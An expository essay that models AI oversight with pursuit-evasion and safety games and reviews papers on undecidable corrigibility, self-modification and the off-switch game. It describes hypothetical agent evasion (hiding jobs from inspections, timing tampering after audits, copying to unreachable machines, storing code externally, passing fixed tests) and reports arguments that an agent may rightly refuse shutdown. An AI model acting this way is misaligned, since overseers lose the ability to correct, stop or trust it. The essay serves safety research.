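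Preparation can make up for any difference in speed if the angel never turns back. Conway and Andreas Blass proved that the devil can catch an angel of any power if she must move north on every turn. He chooses a row extremely far north and removes one square out of every *M* in the part she can reach. When she has covered half the distance, that part is half as wide, so he can go over it again in half the time and remove a second square from each group of *M*. After *M* passes, he has removed every square in that row that she can still reach. He repeats this with the rows below until the barrier is too thick for her to jump.

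The software company can do something similar. Its maintenance agent can write a fix in countless ways, but if every fix has to pass through the release system to reach customers, the engineers don't need to follow all of them. They can put the barrier at the release system before the agent gets there. The barrier fails if the agent finds a way to reach customers without going through the release system.

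### How an angel of power 2 gets away

Plausible strategies for the angel tend to fail. For example, Conway describes an angel that keeps away from nearby removed squares. The devil builds a horseshoe-shaped trap a light-year across and drives her into it by repeatedly removing the square just behind her. Gács (2007), in *The Angel Wins*, emphasises that she has to avoid encirclement on every scale at once, in both the short and long term.

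Máthé found a simpler proof. He first showed that a devil who can trap the angel in some bounded region can also do so while playing "nice", which means never removing a square that she has visited or could have jumped to earlier. Against a nice devil the angel can always retreat, so she never gets stuck. She wins the original game if she can leave every bounded region against a nice devil.

Her strategy is to follow a wall. She imagines that the devil removed the entire western half of the board before the game, puts her left hand on the edge and walks north, keeping her hand on the wall wherever it leads. She passes at least two sides of removed squares every turn. Because *n* squares joined into one wall expose at most 2*n* + 2 sides, the devil adds only about two sides per turn to a long wall, too few to lead her back to where she started.

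To prove this, Máthé supposes that the wall leads her back down to her starting line on turn *t*. By then, the devil has removed at most *t* squares and she has passed at least 2*t* − 1 sides. Máthé then cuts off the original wall at some great height *N*, stops the devil, and lets her walk on around the whole wall to her starting point. The full loop has at least 2*N* + 2*t* + 4 sides, and a wall with that many sides needs at least *N* + *t* + 1 squares. But the wall has only the *N* original squares and at most *t* from the devil, which is a contradiction. She therefore never passes the same side twice, and since a bounded region contains only finitely many sides, she must eventually leave it.

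Kloster's angel heads north and accepts a detour only if the extra distance is at most twice the number of removed squares the detour avoids. Kloster shows that the devil can still send her any distance in any direction, or round a spiral any number of times, by building walls ahead of her. He can do this forever without ever being able to stop her. An overseer could likewise find that an agent responds to every new restriction and mistake this for the power to intervene.

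Speed decides the game only because the board is two-dimensional. On a line, the devil beats an angel of any power *k*, by an argument from a message that Lindauer (2007) quotes in *Conway's Angel and Devil problem*. The devil removes *k* squares in a row on each side of the angel, more than 2*k*² squares from where she starts. This takes him 2*k* turns, and she can travel at most 2*k*² squares in that time. He then removes the squares in between.

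### Containing a fire

In the firefighter problem, a fire starts on finitely many squares and spreads each turn to all neighbouring squares that the firefighter has not removed. Unlike an angel, which is in one place at a time, the fire takes every available move at once. On the chessboard, where a square has eight neighbours, the firefighter can contain every such fire if he removes more than three squares per turn on average, but exactly three is not enough.

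A fixed rate of removal can be enough on a flat board, even though an unchecked fire that starts on one square reaches 8*t* new squares on turn *t*. The firefighter only has to enclose the fire, and a wall around a fire of radius *t* has a length proportional to *t*, which a fixed number of removals per turn can provide. In three dimensions the wall is a surface whose area grows like *t*², so the number of removals per turn has to grow like *t*. In *d* dimensions it has to grow like *t*^(*d*−2).

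*The Containment Game in the plane* (Feldheim and Israeli, 2023) describes a game that includes both the firefighter problem and the angel problem. On turn *t*, a "spreader" occupies *g*(*t*) more squares next to ones it already holds. A "container" then removes squares, averaging *q* per turn. If the spreader adds one square per turn and the container removes one every *k* turns, this is the angel problem with power *k*. If there is no limit on *g*(*t*), it is the firefighter problem.

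Their main theorem is that a spreader can be as hard to contain as a fire while occupying far less of the board. If *g*(*t*) = *C* · *t*^(6/7) for a large enough constant *C*, the container needs more than three removals per turn, as against a fire, even though *t*^(6/7) becomes a vanishing share of the 8*t* squares that an unchecked fire would add. The spreader advances in a thin line of widely spaced squares, each of which stands in for a whole segment of fire. If the container blocks one of them at close range, the squares around it spread in full until they have made up the loss. Against slower growth, *g*(*t*) = *c* · √*t* with *c* below 1/6, exactly three removals per turn suffice. Feldheim and Israeli conjecture that any growth rate *t*^(1/2+ε), with ε above zero, is as hard to contain as fire.

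This result suggests that an overseer should not judge an agent's reach only by the options it has taken up so far. An agent with footholds in a few well-separated systems can require as much blocking as one that is present everywhere, because the overseer has to close off the places each foothold could lead.

*Maker-Breaker Percolation Games II* (Day and Falgas-Ravry, 2020) compares the two rates more directly. Each turn, a builder makes *p* connections in a network permanently safe, and a cutter cuts *q* connections that are not yet safe. The cutter wins if the part of the network still connected to the starting point becomes finite. On a square grid, the builder wins if *p* is at least 2*q*, and the cutter wins if *q* is at least 2*p*. Most cases between these limits remain open. On a tree in which every point has *d* connections, the builder wins if and only if *p*(*d* − 2) is at least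 *q*. With ten connections at each point, the cutter therefore needs more than eight cuts for every connection the builder secures.

| Where the game takes place | What one player does each turn | What the other player needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| Line | jumps up to *k* squares, for any *k* | one removal per turn |
| Chessboard | takes *s* king's steps on average | one removal per turn, if *s* is below 2 |
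| Chessboard | spreads to every neighbouring square | more than three removals per turn |
| *d*-dimensional grid | spreads to every neighbouring cell | removals per turn that grow like *t*^(*d*−2) |
| Tree with *d* connections at each point | secures *p* connections | more than *p*(*d* − 2) cuts per turn |

Containing an agent takes more blocking when each place leads to more new places. The same company's systems can include an approval process with five steps in sequence, which is close to a line, and an administrator account that can create more administrator accounts, which is much more like a tree.

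### Seeing the agent late

In all of these games both players see everything. Bernstein and colleagues study a version in which the devil sees each of the angel's moves late. Their angel has power 1 and is "*s*-sneaky", which means that the devil learns where she was in round *k* only in round *s* + *k*. She makes *s* moves before he removes anything, and he makes his first removal without having seen any of them.

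The devil still wins, however long the delay *s*, and he does not need to randomise. The angel can be at most *s* squares from where he last saw her, give or take a square for turn order, so he makes each wall wide enough to cover every place she might be. This takes more space. Under Bernstein and colleagues' condition, his construction needs a box 161 squares across with no delay and 961 squares across with a delay of ten rounds. He has enough room because the board has no edge, and he is fast enough against an angel of power 1. He loses to an angel of power 2 even with perfect sight.

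An overseer who cannot fully observe the agent usually has less margin for error. At 30 metres per second, the car in the earlier braking example needs 75 metres to stop, but 105 if the driver sees the road one second late. If the traffic is 90 metres ahead, that delay is enough to prevent the car from stopping in time.

Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, study this problem on finite graphs, motivated by cars that exchange data over limited bandwidth. At each turn, the controller must choose a move using only what happened up to δ steps earlier. If she can win with a given delay, she can also win with any shorter one. For safety games on a finite graph, there is also a "decisive" delay, at most exponential in the size of the graph, and a controller who can win with that delay can win with any longer one.

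A controller who sees the current state without delay can choose a safe move from that state alone. If her observations are delayed, she may have to work out the current state by remembering her own recent moves. In one of Fränzle and colleagues' examples, the last state she can see leaves two possibilities for the present one, each with a different safe move, and she can tell them apart only by recalling what she did two steps ago.

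Two papers use such games to build shields that still work when observations arrive late. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) starts from the states that are safe without delay and removes those that become unsafe as the delay grows. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds the worst-case delay into the game before it computes the shield. For the maintenance agent, the calculation would have to use the longest time that logs ever take to reach the engineers. If logs take two minutes on average but nine hours on a Saturday night, it would have to use at least nine hours.

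### When neither side has a sure strategy

If players move at the same time, or one hides a move until the other has replied, Gale and Stewart's theorem no longer applies, and sometimes neither player has a winning strategy.

Suppose an agent hides an unauthorised job on one of two servers, and the engineers have time to inspect only one server before the job runs. If they don't find the job, they can no longer intervene.

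| | Agent uses server 1 | Agent uses server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers inspect server 1 | engineers win | agent wins |
| Engineers inspect server 2 | agent wins | engineers win |

If the engineers always inspect the same server, an agent using the other one evades them. The agent has the same problem, since whichever server it uses, an inspection there would catch it. So neither side has a strategy that wins against everything the other might do. The engineers would have such a strategy if they could see where the job was before they inspected.

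The engineers can still guarantee themselves some chance of catching the job if they choose which server to inspect at random. If they inspect server 1 with probability *x*, they catch a job there with probability *x* and a job on server 2 with probability 1 − *x*. The lower of these two chances is highest when *x* is one half, so flipping a coin gives the engineers a 50% chance whatever the agent does. The agent can hold them to 50% by flipping its own coin. This 50% is the value of the game, the best chance that each side can secure against any opponent. With ten servers and three inspections, the engineers' chance would be 30%. They also have to keep the coin's result secret, because an agent that knows which server they will inspect can always use the other one.

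The effect of such a chance over an open-ended deployment depends on what happens after a catch or a miss. If the agent can try every night and a single miss is fatal, the engineers have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten nights, and their chance of survival approaches zero as the deployment continues. If a miss is fatal but the first catch removes the agent for good, their chance of surviving the whole deployment is one half. If misses are harmless and the first catch removes the agent, the engineers will, with probability 1, catch an agent that keeps trying. This is still weaker than a sure strategy, because an endless run of wrong guesses is possible even though its probability is zero.

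Delay can have the same effect even if the players take turns. Fränzle and colleagues show that in some safety games with delay, neither side has a strategy that is sure to win. They also show that for every fraction between 0 and 1, there is a game in which the delayed controller's best strategy wins with exactly that probability.

### Moves that never come to light

In *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring*, Shmaya (2009) proves that a game in which players may hide their moves still has a value if every move eventually comes to light, even after a long and variable delay. The theorem assumes a finite set of moves, a Borel winning set and players who never forget what they have learned. It covers games in which both players move simultaneously and reveal their choices after each round.

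If moves can stay hidden forever, the game may have no value. Shmaya's example is an endurance contest, but the same rules fit an audit. Suppose an overseer can inspect a system only once, at a time of its choosing. The agent wins if it tampers with the system at some point and the overseer does not inspect it afterwards. Otherwise, the overseer wins.

If logs reveal tampering after a fixed delay, however long, the overseer is certain to win by waiting until they show tampering and then inspecting. Without logs, neither side can guarantee anything. Whatever inspection schedule the overseer commits to, even a random one, the agent can wait to tamper until any inspection has almost certainly happened. The overseer can likewise respond to any plan the agent commits to by inspecting so late that the tampering has almost certainly taken place. In practice the company would inspect more than once,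 and if it kept inspecting forever it would find the tampering eventually, though perhaps too late.

Permanence avoids this difficulty because its winning plays form a closed set. Shmaya shows that a game with such a goal has a value even if some moves are never revealed, as long as there are finitely many moves and no player forgets anything. The overseer's best chance of winning is then a definite number, though it may be zero. A company can easily violate the memory condition, for example if an engineer notices something odd in March and leaves in June without writing it down.

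### Where the comparison breaks down

The devil removes one square at a time, but a real overseer can close many options at once. The company can revoke a credential that opens fifty servers, or cut the agent's network access altogether. This changes the result, because an angel of power 2 has at most 24 other squares within reach, and a devil who could save up 24 removals and use them together would trap her in a single turn. Feldheim and Israeli make a similar observation about the simplified, wedge-shaped board they use for part of their proof, where a container who may save up removals beats any spreader that grows more slowly than in proportion to *t*, however few removals he earns per turn. A working shutdown is a saved-up move of this kind, provided it reaches everything the agent can use.

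Real agents also start with limited room. On a finite board the devil always wins eventually, because the angel runs out of squares. But a finite board has an edge, and an agent may need to cross it only once, for example by copying itself to a machine that the overseer cannot reach. The board can also grow, since every supplier that the company connects to its systems adds squares that nobody has examined yet.

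In one respect, the overseer's task is harder than it is in the games. Conway observes that the devil can never make a mistake, because removing a square can only hinder the angel. But the company can make a mistake by closing a route that the agent needs for its work. Releases then stop, and the engineers will probably reopen the route, whereas a removed square never comes back.

The angel and the fire are also worst-case opponents within the rules of their games. An agent that doesn't want to escape may leave most of its options unused. If an agent does want to escape, whether it could find new options faster than its overseer closes them depends on the gap in ability between the two, which these games can't measure.

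The question that carries over from the game is what each closure removes. If every new tool gets its access through a single gateway, the company can cut them all off by closing the gateway, and the number of tools hardly matters. If engineers can also connect tools to the agent directly, somebody has to find and close each of those connections separately, which is much closer to the devil's game.

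## What can be verified about an agent that runs without limit

An overseer might read an agent's code or test it to determine whether it will ever take away the overseer's power to intervene. This would be an alternative to blocking every way the agent could do so in advance. For some questions of this kind, no method works for every agent.

### The halting problem and corrigibility

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Suppose a program *H* always gave the right answer. One could then write a program *D* that takes the code of any program, uses *H* to find out whether that program halts when given its own code, and halts only if that program does not. Given its own code, *D* would halt exactly if it does not halt, so *H* cannot exist. Turing's result rules out a single method that works for every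 program, but it is still easy to tell whether many individual programs halt.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses the halting problem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility, for example by disabling its stop command. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that does nothing but simulate *P* step by step and disable its stop command if *P* halts. This agent violates corrigibility exactly if *P* halts, so an algorithm that could decide the question for every agent and environment would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

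Nobody would deploy the agent in this proof, but Nayebi considers a more realistic case in which an attacker has overwritten a safe agent and the overseer can no longer assume anything about its code. The software company's maintenance agent is also closer to the general case than it looks, because it runs scripts and tests that other people wrote, which can contain any program.

### Waiting can confirm a violation but not its absence

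A violation of corrigibility, like a loss in a safety game, happens at some finite time. Someone with a copy of the agent and its environment could simulate every possible run for one step, then for two steps, and so on. This search will eventually find a violation if there is any chance of one. Otherwise it never ends, and the results up to any given step can't show whether there is no chance of a violation or the search just hasn't found one yet.

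There is also no general way to compute, from an agent's code and environment, a date by which any violation must have happened. If there were, one could simulate the agent up to that date and learn whether it ever commits a violation, which no general method can determine. Ten years without a violation may therefore be good evidence about the agent, but they cannot prove that it will commit none in the eleventh.

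Logicians sort questions like these into levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. The set of agents that might violate corrigibility is in the level Σ₁, which means a finite search can confirm that an agent belongs to the set. The set of permanently safe agents is in Π₁, which means a finite search can confirm that an agent does not belong to it.

Nayebi's Corollary 1 puts the set of eventual violators in the wrong class. The corollary covers agents that can consult an outside source of answers, such as the record of an oversight protocol in which two AI systems debate before a judge. If the source is at level *k*, the corollary puts the violators in Π at level *k* + 1. But the derivation describes the agents that never violate, so the violators belong in Σ at that level. Without an outside source, if the violators were in Π₁ as well as Σ₁, one could run both searches at once and wait for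 one to finish, which would decide the question that Nayebi proves undecidable. The mistake doesn't affect the corollary's main point, that a more powerful source of answers does not settle the question for agents that can use the same source.

### When the agent rewrites itself

Even if the company had established that the agent is safe today, it would still want to know whether the agent will be safe after it next modifies itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) represents self-modification as a rule that turns any program's code into its successor's code. It then uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 extension of Turing's result, which says that no algorithm can decide from a program's code whether what the program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

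A program preserves a property if it and its successor both have it or both lack it. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that if two programs compute the same thing, so do their successors, so whether a program preserves a property depends only on what it computes. If some programs preserve the property and others don't, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide which ones do.

In his example, the property is giving an answer on every input, and the rule deletes every answer except the one for input 0. No program has the property after this deletion, so the programs that lose it are exactly those that had it. Deciding whether a program preserves the property therefore means deciding whether it has the property now, which is undecidable.

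Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a property holds now, no algorithm can decide whether it will survive the next step. This is false for his own example, where a program that has the property always loses it at the next step, but true for some other update rules. Suppose an agent obeys every stop command but stores an arbitrary program, and its update produces a successor that runs the stored program and ignores stop commands once that program halts. Knowing that the present agent obeys stop commands does not help predict whether its successor always will.

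He also argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This is too strong, because the theorem assumes a rule that destroys the property in at least one case. The company could let the agent rewrite everything except a fixed module, placed between the agent and its tools, that cuts off all actions on a stop command. The agent's behaviour could then change forever without affecting the stop command.

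### Compliant but no longer correctable

Being able to intervene includes being able to correct the agent, and an agent might stop responding to correction without misbehaving. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. It edits its own learning rule to do better at its tasks, and the weight on corrections shrinks towards zero. The agent still works well, passes familiar tests and runs its training updates, but corrections barely change it. The company could still shut this agent down, but might be unable to teach it a new rule about customer data.

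The evidence that this happens is thin. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on a synthetic task, stopping at a fixed budget in one condition and doing 2.4 times as much updating in the other. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When they applied the same corrections to both, the average gain on held-out data was 0.0050 for the first classifier and 0.0044 for the second, but the reported spreads were 0.0039 and 0.0033, far larger than the difference between the two gains. The experiment illustrates the idea but provides little evidence about deployed agents, and neither classifier could modify its own learning rule.

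One proposed audit is more useful than an ordinary behavioural test, which would only show whether the agent already does the right thing. In this audit, the overseer gives the agent a fixed batch of corrections and checks whether its behaviour also changes in related cases outside the batch.

### The argument that permanent control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes the much broader claim that nobody can guarantee permanent control of an AI system more capable than people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, including some the speakers left unstated. Their reconstruction of Yampolskiy's argument lets readers examine each step.

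He first compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. Perpetual motion is impossible in any design because energy is conserved. No known conservation law rules out permanent control, and in some safety games the overseer can keep control forever. The comparison therefore depends entirely on the other premises.

One of these is that AI systems will keep learning, modify themselves, and deal with a changing world that includes malicious people. This is a reasonable forecast for many agents, but it is partly a choice, since the people who deploy an agent decide how much it may modify itself.

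Yampolskiy adds that existential risks allow no second chance. If so, safeguards against them must never fail. This reasoning applies to human extinction, but a company can recover from most lapses, for example by restoring a deleted database from a backup. Koçak and colleagues contrast his argument with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects gradual development in which people keep finding countermeasures. They trace the disagreement largely to different expectations about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable.

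Another premise is that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. The language models added a related unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. That history is a good reason for doubt, but the requirement is too strong, because some bugs, such as one in how the agent formats a report, don't threaten the stop command. The parts that need to keep working are the shutdown system and whatever the agent could use to get around it, which together may be far smaller than the whole.

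He also says that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it. A proof about a mathematical model can be complete, but the real hardware, software and surroundings may not match the model. That uncertainty grows if the agent can change them.

The hardest premise to answer is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself. The company might verify every line of the agent's program while the agent keeps instructions in a shared document and reads them back the next day. The company would have to verify everything the agent can write to and later read or run, or else restrict where it can write. Such a restriction is difficult to impose on an agent whose job is to write software.

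Together, these premises make a strong case against promising permanent safety for an unrestricted, self-modifying system. They do not show that people will lose control, or that they could not regain it or keep the risk small.

Remmelt Ellen's *Designing for perpetual control* quotes Yampolskiy's comparison and goes further. Ellen imagines a machine that keeps modifying itself in response to the world, and supposes that only a tiny fraction of the paths it could take are safe. He suggests that, given enough time, it will end up on an unsafe one.

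Ellen's conclusion does not follow if something selects the path. In the six-state game between an agent and an overseer, if both players move at random, they eventually reach the loss state with probability 1, so the safe paths have a combined probability of zero. Yet an overseer that never grants wide permissions stays safe forever. Ellen's argument also needs the premise that no way of selecting the path can keep working as the machine changes.

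Establishing that premise is a research programme in itself. *Limits to Control*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes three aims: to find fundamental limits to control, to find dynamics that exceed those limits, and to derive a contradiction with long-term safety. The programme concerns "fully autonomous AI", which the page defines as machinery that maintains itself without humans or other organic life. The maintenance agent still depends on people for electricity, servers and money, so a theorem of this kind, even if proved, might not apply to it.

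### Choosing an agent that people can verify

The undecidability theorems show that no algorithm can verify every agent, but the company only has to verify one. It could choose an agent whose design makes a proof possible, such as one that runs a short, fixed routine before every action and halts if the routine finds a stop command. Engineers can prove properties of such a routine.

The company may still be able to verify the stop routine if the agent modifies itself. It could require every update to come with a proof that the update preserves the routine, an approach called proof-carrying code. Checking such a proof is mechanical, though finding one may be hard. If the checker is sound and the agent cannot bypass it, every accepted version preserves the stop routine.

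This restricts which agents the company can run, because it would have to reject a safe and useful update if nobody could find a proof for it. Engineers also cannot tell from a large language model's billions of weights what it will do, so in practice the proof would probably cover the software around the model. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to agents they can verify. If an attacker replaced the agent, a proof about the original would not cover the replacement.

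### Systems with finitely many states

A real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem does not strictly apply to it. A closed, deterministic machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. After that many steps it must have repeated a state, and from then on it repeats the same sequence of states, so if it has not violated corrigibility by then, it never will.

That can take too long, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Engineers can often avoid listing states one by one, but Gumbau Mezquita points out that the general problem is PSPACE-hard for properties expressed in a sufficiently rich language. No method can therefore solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem unless P = PSPACE, which most computer scientists doubt but no one has disproved.

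Verification also requires the system to stay fixed. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite structures, although it is possible to check any single finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita reads these structures as possible hardware configurations. If a company keeps adding servers, checking its current configuration does not establish that a property will hold in later ones, and there may be no general method for checking every future configuration.

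### Checking a limited period

Another option is to ask only about the next *H* steps. This is decidable if the agent and its environment have finitely many possible outcomes at each step, because one can simulate every possible run. But with two outcomes per step, 100 steps give about 10³⁰ runs.

Nayebi claims in Proposition 5 that a randomised test can efficiently check whether an agent is safe, meaning that it has zero chance of a violation within *H* steps. The verifier simulates many runs and records whether each contains a violation, with some random noise to protect private data. It declares the agent safe if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below one quarter. But this test cannot distinguish a zero chance from a small one. With enough runs to average out the noise, an agent that disables its stop command in 1% of them would almost always pass.

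Probably no efficient test can close this gap. An agent could guess the solution to a huge Sudoku at random and disable its stop command only if the guess is right. It would then have a chance of violating corrigibility exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An efficient test for whether that chance is zero would therefore also determine whether such puzzles have solutions, and most computer scientists believe no efficient method can do that.

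Sampling can still give an upper bound on how often violations happen. If 3,000 independent runs contain no violation, the verifier can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, since an agent with that rate would avoid violations in all of them only about 5% of the time. This holds only if the simulated runs resemble the real deployment, and they might not if the agent can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

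Even a perfect check of the first *H* steps gives no information about step *H* + 1. Nayebi discusses horizons of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which are typical of safety tests on conversations. The maintenance agent could process that many tokens while handling its first bug report of the day.

### Blocking an action without predicting it

An overseer with a winning strategy does not need to know what the agent will do. The agent in the earlier example tries to disable its stop command if program *P* halts, and nobody has a general method for predicting whether it will try. But if the request to disable the stop command has to pass through a gateway that always refuses it, the attempt fails whether or not *P* halts.

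Engineers may be able to prove that a gateway correctly refuses a short list of commands, because that job is much simpler than judging everything an agent does. This partly answers Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any system able to verify a general AI system must itself be general, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. The argument may still hold for a supervisor that does have to judge everything.

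A simple gateway can apply only simple rules. It can refuse every direct change to the shutdown system, but it cannot reliably identify every software release that would weaken that system, because this depends on what the release's code will do when it runs, and the code could be any program. To be safe, the gateway would have to refuse every release whose effect it could not determine, including many harmless ones. As with any winning strategy, the guarantee also depends on a complete list of the agent's moves.

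### Certifying the agent again and again

Since nobody can check an endless deployment all at once, the company could certify the agent for a limited period, such as 30 days, and repeat the check before the period ends. Each check would then need to cover only the next 30 days. If a new certificate were not ready in time, the company would shut the agent down so that it never ran on an expired one.

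An agent could appear to behave perfectly for 30 days while arranging to block the next inspection. The certificate should therefore establish both that the agent will not break the stop command during the period and that the company will still be able to inspect it and shut it down at the end. If every certificate is correct, the stop command still works at the start of each new period, and the company can intervene for as long as the checks continue. A safety filter works by the same induction, applied to single actions instead of months.

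No number of past certificates shows that the next check will succeed. The company's procedure keeps it safe as long as each new check is correct and the company acts on the result. Since there is no proof that a useful agent will always pass, staying safe indefinitely might eventually require the company to shut the agent down and do without it.

A certificate covers only the version that the company examined, so the company should also run a check whenever the model, tools or permissions change. Gumbau Mezquita notes that if the check happens after an update, the new system acts before anyone has certified it. The company can avoid this by keeping the old version running until the check is finished, but if the check takes two days, customers wait two days longer for an update that may fix a security hole.

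The company can delay its own update, but it cannot stop changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a supplier changing a server overnight or an attacker publishing a new technique. If the certificate did not allow for such changes, it may stop being valid before anyone notices.

The checks can also all miss the same violation. Gumbau Mezquita argues that for every limited checking scheme that never rejects correct evidence, some sequence of versions would pass every check while violating the property throughout. With a fixed set of tests, for example, every version could misbehave only on an input that the tests leave out. Changing the tests each time makes this harder to exploit but still leaves most inputs untested. If each certificate also carries a small chance of error, those chances can add up over the deployment.

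Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the check. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a self-modification only if it preserves the agent's usefulness and its ability to learn from corrections, and they stress that this test fails if the agent can rewrite it. The software company would therefore need to store the tests and their results, and control certificate renewal, on systems that the maintenance agent does not maintain.

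## Whether a learning agent keeps a reason to defer

An overseer would depend less on gateways and repeated checks if the agent had its own reason to let people stop it. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist being stopped, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an agent can have a reason to defer if its goal is to do what a person wants and it is unsure what that is. But an agent in an open-ended deployment keeps learning what people want, so this reason may not last.

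### The off-switch game

The game consists of a single decision. Suppose the software company's maintenance agent has prepared an update whose value to the company is *U*, which is negative if the update does harm. The engineer on duty knows *U*, but the agent has only a probability distribution for it. The agent has three options:

- It can release the update without asking, for example by disabling its off switch first. The result is worth *U*.
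- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the update and wait. The engineer then either allows the update, which is worth *U*, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

The agent and the engineer both want the most valuable result. A rational engineer allows the update if *U* is positive and switches the agent off if it is negative, so waiting is worth max(*U*, 0). The agent's expected gain from waiting rather than acting is

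E[max(*U*, 0)] − E[*U*] = E[max(−*U*, 0)]

The benefit of waiting for the engineer, rather than going ahead with the update, is the average harm that the engineer would prevent. This benefit is never negative, and it is above zero if the agent sees any chance that the update is harmful. Similarly, the agent does better by waiting than by switching itself off if it sees any chance that the update is good. An agent that is unsure whether the update helps or harms therefore does best by letting the engineer decide.

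The argument holds only if the engineer's choice depends on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, she would block good updates as often as bad ones. The agent would then do at least as well without waiting for her, by acting or shutting down, whichever had the higher expected value.

### How learning weakens the reason

Suppose the agent's distribution for *U* is normal with mean *μ* = 1 and standard deviation *σ*. The gain from asking is then *σφ*(*μ*/*σ*) − *μΦ*(−*μ*/*σ*), where *φ* is the standard normal density and *Φ* its cumulative distribution. Suppose also that delay and the use of the engineer's time reduce the gain from each question by 0.05.

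| Standard deviation | Chance the update is harmful | Gain from asking | Gain after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 0.85 | 12% | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | −0.046 |

The agent asks when its estimate of the update's value has a standard deviation of 2. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the agent acts without asking because it is more confident in its estimate, even though the estimate itself is the same.

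Learning can produce this change quickly. If the agent starts with a standard deviation of 2 and each new piece of evidence is as noisy as its starting estimate, its standard deviation after *n* pieces is 2/√(*n* + 1). As long as the mean stays at 1, the gain from asking is 0.059 after four pieces and 0.044 after five, so the agent stops asking after the fifth. The evidence can include the engineer's earlier answers about similar updates, so asking questions can eventually remove the agent's reason to ask more.

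An agent that expects the company's preferences to change will start asking again. Suppose its uncertainty about those preferences has fallen to a standard deviation of 0.5, but it assumes that they drift randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 a month. Without new evidence, its uncertainty would pass 0.85 after about a year, and asking would be worthwhile again. An agent that assumes preferences never change would go on acting alone. A new kind of task has a similar effect to drift, because the agent has little evidence about it.

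Developers could try to keep the agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

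Once an agent has learned everything it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from their instructions and has no further reason to defer. Critics of this approach call this problem "fully updated deference". Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme version, in which a sufficiently advanced agent takes its programmers apart to learn everything about them and then does whatever it has concluded is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a milder version. In their game, the engineer's decision is the agent's only source of information. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

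The problem is worse if the agent's starting assumptions are wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system has a reason to listen to people about the colour because it is unsure which one they prefer, but it is certain that it should make paperclips, so no objection to them would change its plan.

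Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want should sometimes refuse to shut down, just as good parents don't comply when a toddler in a rage wishes them dead. They also argue that wrong starting assumptions would ruin any method of learning human values, so the objection applies not only to those that rely on uncertainty. Some add that the critics ask for the impossible, since no rational learner could treat the same people's instructions as new information forever.

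The reply about wrong assumptions doesn't address the critics' main concern. They want people to be able to correct an agent because its method of learning values might fail. The agent's uncertainty can't provide that backup if it disappears when learning ends, whether or not the agent has learned the right thing. The toddler reply is a defense of the results an agent produces, not of the overseer's power to intervene. The company can't tell an agent that rightly ignores a stop command from one that wrongly ignores it, and it can't stop either one by giving the command.

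Some researchers therefore look for designs in which the agent defers no matter how much it knows. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires the agent's preferences about outcomes to be independent of its preferences about shutdown.

### Human error, and the difference between asking and obeying

The off-switch game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move, but for an overseer they are very different. The agent with a standard deviation of 0.5 stops asking because the drawbacks of asking outweigh the benefits. If a rational engineer noticed the update anyway and ordered the agent to stop, the agent could infer from the order that *U* is negative and would have a reason to obey, however confident it had been.

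If the engineer makes mistakes, the agent may also have a reason to disobey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an engineer who allows an update with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)). She is nearly always right when *β* is close to zero and close to tossing a coin when it is large, and for any *β* her mistakes are most common when little is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that if the agent's distribution is normal and asking is free, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

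|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*)

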